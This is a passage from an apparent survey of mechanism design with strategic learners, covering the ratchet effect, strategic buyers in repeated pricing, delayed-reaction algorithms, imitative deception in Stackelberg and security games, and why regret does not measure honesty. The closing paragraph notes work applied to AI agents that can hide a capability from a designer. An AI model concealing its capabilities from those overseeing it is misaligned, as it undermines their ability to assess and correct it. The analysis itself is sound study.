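Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave a wide gap between their upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds. Their method needs signals as well as payments to learn the utilities of more than one player, and they ask whether payments alone could be enough. The method also assumes that the designer sees every player's strategy in each round, which is unrealistic in games with several moves. For such games, Zhang, Farina and colleagues leave open, even when utilities are known, how a designer who sees only the players' moves can find the best equilibrium while steering.

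A designer can sometimes steer players without learning their full utility functions. The lower bound in the table for 2 to 30 players applies to learning the whole game, and most of that information concerns outcomes the designer never wants to bring about. A designer who already knows that a target is an equilibrium can use the simple bonus without learning anything more. With a single agent, Zhang and Parkes's search can also stop early. Zhang, Chen and colleagues know of no comparable method for several no-regret learners when the designer must also discover which outcome is worth reaching.

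## Players who hide their utilities to gain later, from 1985

When the designer searched for Ana's gain from not treating by halving the possible range, she judged each offer only by what it would earn her that season. Her gain was 2.3, so honest answers earned her a total of 0.9 over the four seasons of the search and 0.2 in each later season, when the designer paid her 2.5. If she had refused every offer, the four offers would have risen from 3 to 4.75, and the designer would have concluded that her gain was close to 5 and paid her 5 from then on. She would have given up 0.9 during the search and earned 2.7 in every later season.

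### The rent a player protects

Suppose treatment costs 2 for three in five farmers and 4 for the rest. The designer values treatment at 6 and knows these proportions, but not each farmer's cost. If it offers 4, every farmer treats, and those with a cost of 2 keep the extra 2 as an information rent, because they could pass for farmers with a cost of 4.

The designer can reduce the rent if farmers can treat part of their land. It could ask farmers with the higher cost to treat only a share $x$, for a payment of $4x$. A farmer with the lower cost could take the same deal and keep $4x - 2x$, so the designer must leave her at least that much to get her to treat everything. With costs $c_L$ and $c_H$, and a share $x_H$ for the high-cost farmers, the rent is

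$$(c_H - c_L)\,x_H.$$

To lower the rent, the designer must therefore accept less treatment by high-cost farmers. In the example, the designer expects to net $0.6(4 - 2x) + 0.4(2x) = 2.4 - 0.4x$ per farmer, which is highest at $x = 0$. It therefore offers 2, and only the low-cost farmers treat.

Suppose there are two seasons, Ana's cost is 2, and the designer offers 3 in the first. If she accepts, the designer knows that her cost is 2 and offers only 2 in the second season, so she earns 1 in total. If she refuses, the designer assumes she is a high-cost farmer and offers 4, so she earns 2, but a season later. Let $\delta$ be her discount factor, the value she puts today on 1 received next season. She refuses the first offer if $2\delta > 1$, or $\delta > 1/2$. If the arrangement continues forever, her later earnings are worth $2\delta/(1-\delta)$ to her today, and she refuses if $\delta >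 1/3$.

### The ratchet effect

In planned economies, a factory manager who exceeded one year's target got a higher target the next, so managers held output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed it as a game between a planner, who revises the incentives as it learns, and a firm that knows its own productivity.

In the two-season example, the designer can still get Ana to reveal her cost, but it has to compensate her for the rent she loses. Its first offer must be at least $2 + 2\delta$, or 3.8 if $\delta = 0.9$. The table compares this plan with two others, assuming the designer has the same discount factor.

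| Plan | Low-cost farmers | High-cost farmers | Designer's expected net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 2 in both seasons** | treat twice | never treat | 4.56 |
| **Offer 3.8, then 2 or 4 depending on the answer** | treat twice | treat in the second season | 4.20 |
| **Offer 4, then 2** | treat twice | treat in the first season | 4.16 |

The best plan requires the designer to ignore what it learns. If it has promised to offer 2 in both seasons, a low-cost farmer gains nothing by refusing, so she accepts. But once a farmer has refused, the designer knows that her cost is 4 and could net 2 by breaking its promise and offering 4. If low-cost farmers expect this, they refuse too, so the designer does better by committing to its future terms.

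Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulator who cannot make such a commitment. If the firm's cost can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period contract makes the firm reveal its cost in every case. A firm that reveals its cost earns no rent in the second period. If it instead imitates a firm with a slightly higher cost, it loses almost nothing in the first period and keeps some rent in the second.

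They also found that a payment meant to make low-cost farmers reveal their costs can attract high-cost farmers. Suppose the farmers and the designer expect to deal with each other forever and $\delta$ is above 1/2. The designer must then offer more than 4 to persuade a low-cost farmer to reveal that her cost is low. High-cost farmers accept this offer too, and stop treating when the designer lowers the payment to 2.

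### A seller and a patient buyer

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem for a seller who doesn't know even the probabilities of the buyer's possible valuations. Their motivation was online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of page views a day and is sometimes the only bidder. In each of $T$ rounds, the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer responds so as to maximize her discounted surplus.

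An ordinary no-regret algorithm does badly here. Suppose the buyer values each page view at 0.5 but refuses every price above 0.01. The algorithm learns to charge about 0.01 and has little regret, because no fixed price would have earned more against those refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the difference between what the seller would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price and what the seller actually earned.

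For a buyer with a constant value $v$, their algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies the price by $\beta = \sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$ after each refusal. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only about 0.1%. What the buyer gains from this depends on her horizon,

$$T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is her discount factor per round. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is about 10 rounds, so a price cut of 0.1% is worth about 1% of one round's price to her. She starts to accept when the price is about 1% below her value. If that value is 0.5, this happens after about 700 refusals, and the seller loses little more than 1% of the revenue it could have had from an honest buyer. If $\gamma = 0.999$, the horizon is about 1,000 rounds, and she waits until the price has fallen to half her value.

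Amin and colleagues prove that the strategic regret of this algorithm is at most of the order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$, and that for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer does not discount the future, $T_\gamma = T$, so the seller's average loss per round does not tend to zero.

A seller can always collect information about a buyer's values, but using it is difficult. If prices are random and do not depend on past answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller soon learns how her values are distributed. But once prices depend on her answers, she has a reason to change those answers.

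When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can work in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it tests each price for a while, then charges the best one for the remaining rounds. An impatient buyer loses a lot by refusing good offers during a long test. After the test, she answers honestly because her answers have no effect on later prices. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the strategic regret is at most $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, where the seller chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

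### Reacting more slowly

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. Their designer acts first in every round, and an agent with private utility responds. The agent knows the designer's algorithm and discounts later rounds by $\gamma$. The designer uses each response only after a delay of $D$ rounds, for example because a third party holds the data back. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the most that today's response can add to the agent's discounted utility is

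$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent therefore never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ today to mislead the designer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.05 for a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0003 for a delay of 100.

On the lake, a low-cost farmer gives up 1 by refusing an offer of 3, and can later gain at most 2 per season. If her discount factor is 0.9, the designer has to wait 29 seasons before reacting to a refusal. In an advertising market, 29 rounds would take very little time.

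The designer's algorithm must also tolerate small lies. A player who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing by giving either answer, so if she refuses 2.5, the designer learns only that her cost is at least $2.5 - \varepsilon$. In games with many actions, answers can be unreliable over complicated regions of the designer's choices. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this for several kinds of game, including security games, in which a defender divides guards among $n$ targets and an attacker picks one.

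A simple way to introduce the delay is to run $D$ copies of an algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues process responses in batches instead, which often replaces the factor of $D$ with an added term. For prices with an unknown demand curve, their bound is of the order $\sqrt T + T_\gamma$, ignoring logarithms. The earlier bound of Amin and colleagues with $\alpha = 1/2$ is $\sqrt T + T_\gamma^2$. With a million rounds and a horizon $T_\gamma$ of 1,000, the newer bound is about 2,000 and the earlier one about a million. But the lower bound of $T_\gamma/12$ still applies, so no delay helps against a buyer who values the future as much as the present.

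### Passing for another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models a follower who picks one of several possible types and behaves as that type throughout, so the leader cannot expose the deception by waiting. The leader knows the possible types and their probabilities, and announces in advance how it will act against each type it might identify.

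In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one. Black market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, which are equally likely. Against an honest type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger patrols each area half the time and gets 0. A type A poacher who behaves like type B gets 1 instead of 0, so the ranger sees only type B behavior and always gets 0.

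The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against type B. Type B then attacks area 2, and the ranger loses only 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would also have to attack area 2, where he expects to lose, so he behaves honestly. The ranger gets 0.2475 on average, almost as much as the 0.25 it would get if poachers never lied.

Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one guaranteed to come reasonably close when there are many types. With a fixed number of types, a computer can find the best policy quickly. The follower's deception can also help the leader. In the lake example, suppose Ana must commit first, and Ben behaves like a farmer who enjoys joint treatment for its own sake. This convinces Ana that he will treat if she does, so she commits to treating. Ben then treats too, as such a farmer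 would, and both get 3 instead of 0.

In security games, where the two sides' interests conflict, the attacker's best lie can leave the leader, who is the defender, with nothing useful. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gets 3 for hitting target A unguarded and 1 for hitting target B unguarded, and the defender loses 1 in either case. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker gets 0.75 on average by hitting A. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender splits the guard's time equally, and the attacker gets 1.5 on average by hitting A.

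That equal division is the defender's maximin strategy, which protects best against the worst possible attack. The defender could have calculated it without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to a maximin strategy, if the attacker can imitate any type that prefers successful attacks to failed ones. As with the poacher, a small change to the defender's policy can make the lie unprofitable. If the defender guards B only 49% of the time when the targets seem equally valuable, an attacker who keeps up the pretence must attack B, and gets about 0.5.

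Gan and colleagues ignore what the attacker loses while the defender is learning, because they assume learning is quick compared with the rest of the game. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies a similar follower outside security games.

### What regret does not measure

The learning method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues requires players to have low regret but doesn't require them to be honest. A player who hides her utility may or may not have low regret.

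Suppose Ana's cost is 2 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The designer offers her 3 in each of the first 100 rounds. In all later rounds, it offers her 2 if she accepted and 4 if she always refused.

| | Ana accepts from the start | Ana refuses 100 times, then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff in the first 100 rounds** | 100 | 0 |
| **Payoff in the other 9,900** | 0 | 19,800 |
| **Payoff from always treating, at the same offers** | 100 | 19,900 |
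| **Regret** | 0 | 100 |

Measured by regret, Ana does better when she earns 100 than when she earns 19,800. Regret is calculated with the offers held fixed, as if she would still have received the later offers of 4 had she treated from the start, but her refusals produced those offers.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a stricter measure, policy regret, which accounts for how the other side would have reacted, but it doesn't solve the problem here. Ana would have earned 100 if she had always treated and nothing if she had never treated. An honest Ana has no policy regret either, because the profitable plan is to refuse first and accept later, which neither fixed action does.

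Ana's regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.01 per round. If the designer always tests for 100 rounds, this average tends to zero as the game gets longer, so she can conceal her cost and still count as a no-regret learner. If the test takes up half the game, concealment leaves her with a regret of 0.5 per round, however long the game is, so the no-regret assumption rules it out. But Ana would earn 10,000 by concealing her cost and only 5,000 by accepting, so a player who looks ahead has good reason to violate the assumption.

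A stricter limit on regret also rules out shorter deceptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a limit of $C\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 in a game of a million rounds if $C = 1$. A player who gave up 1 unit of utility per round to mislead the designer would reach that limit after 1,000 rounds, a tenth of the way through one of the paper's 10,000-round learning phases. Their result is therefore safe for players who use algorithms that keep regret within the limit, but it gives no reason to expect a patient person or firm to use such an algorithm.

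Low regret may not protect the players either. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) assumes that all bidders are no-regret learners and looks for algorithms with a further property concerning how much revenue an auctioneer can collect from the bidders.

### Buying information or receiving it

A designer who cannot trust a player's behaviour may be able to learn about the player's utility in another way. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) compares two ways of doing so in a game played once, where both sides' costs depend on a state that only the agent sees. The designer may pay for a test of the state, or the agent may send a signal about it. The designer then announces how it will react to each of the agent's actions, and the agent acts.

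The table shows the designer's expected cost in two numerical examples, which differ in the payoffs and in the odds of the two states.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer knows the state** | 1 | 1 |
| **Designer knows only the odds** | 2.6 | 2 |
| **Agent chooses what to reveal** | 2.6 | 1 |
| **Designer buys a test** | – | 1.88 |

In the first example, the agent's expected cost is 2.6 if the designer knows only the probabilities of the states and 3 if it knows the actual state, so the agent reveals nothing. In the second example, one state has a probability of 3/4, and a designer who knows only the probabilities prepares for that state. If the other state occurs, the designer's cost is then 5 instead of 1, and the agent's is 2 instead of 1. The agent therefore reveals the state, which lowers its expected cost from 2 to 1.75.

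In the second example, the designer could also buy a test. Velicheti and colleagues assume that more informative tests cost more, and at the price they consider, the designer chooses an imperfect one. After the test, the designer believes the state that was initially more likely has a probability of either 87% or 1%. This saves only 0.12 after subtracting the test's cost, compared with 1 when the agent reveals the state for free.

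Free information never raises the designer's expected cost in this model, because the designer can always ignore it. But the agent must commit to a rule for sending signals before it sees the state. An agent who could choose the signal afterwards would again have a reason to lie. The game also ends after one round, so the agent need not worry about how the designer will use the information later.

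### Claims that a player cannot make

The models above let any type pass for any other, but some claims need proof. A farmer can leave a treatment machine idle to appear less productive, but she cannot treat more run-off than the machine can handle. Green and Laffont (1986) showed that the revelation principle can fail under such limits. Suppose a farmer with a cost of 2 can claim 3, and a farmer with a cost of 3 can claim 4, but a farmer with a cost of 2 cannot claim 4. If the designer wants to treat costs of 3 and 4 alike and a cost of 2 differently, it should let farmers with a cost of 3 claim 4, because farmers with a cost of 2 could copy an honest report of 3. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, excludes such cases by assuming that a type can make every claim open to any type it can imitate. He then proves a revelation principle for relationships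 in which the agent's type changes over time and the agent chooses hidden actions after it reports. His main application is to AI agents, which may be able to hide a capability but cannot demonstrate one they lack. Preventing players from overstating their capability does little against the ratchet effect, because a player who fears higher targets wants to appear less capable and can still do so.
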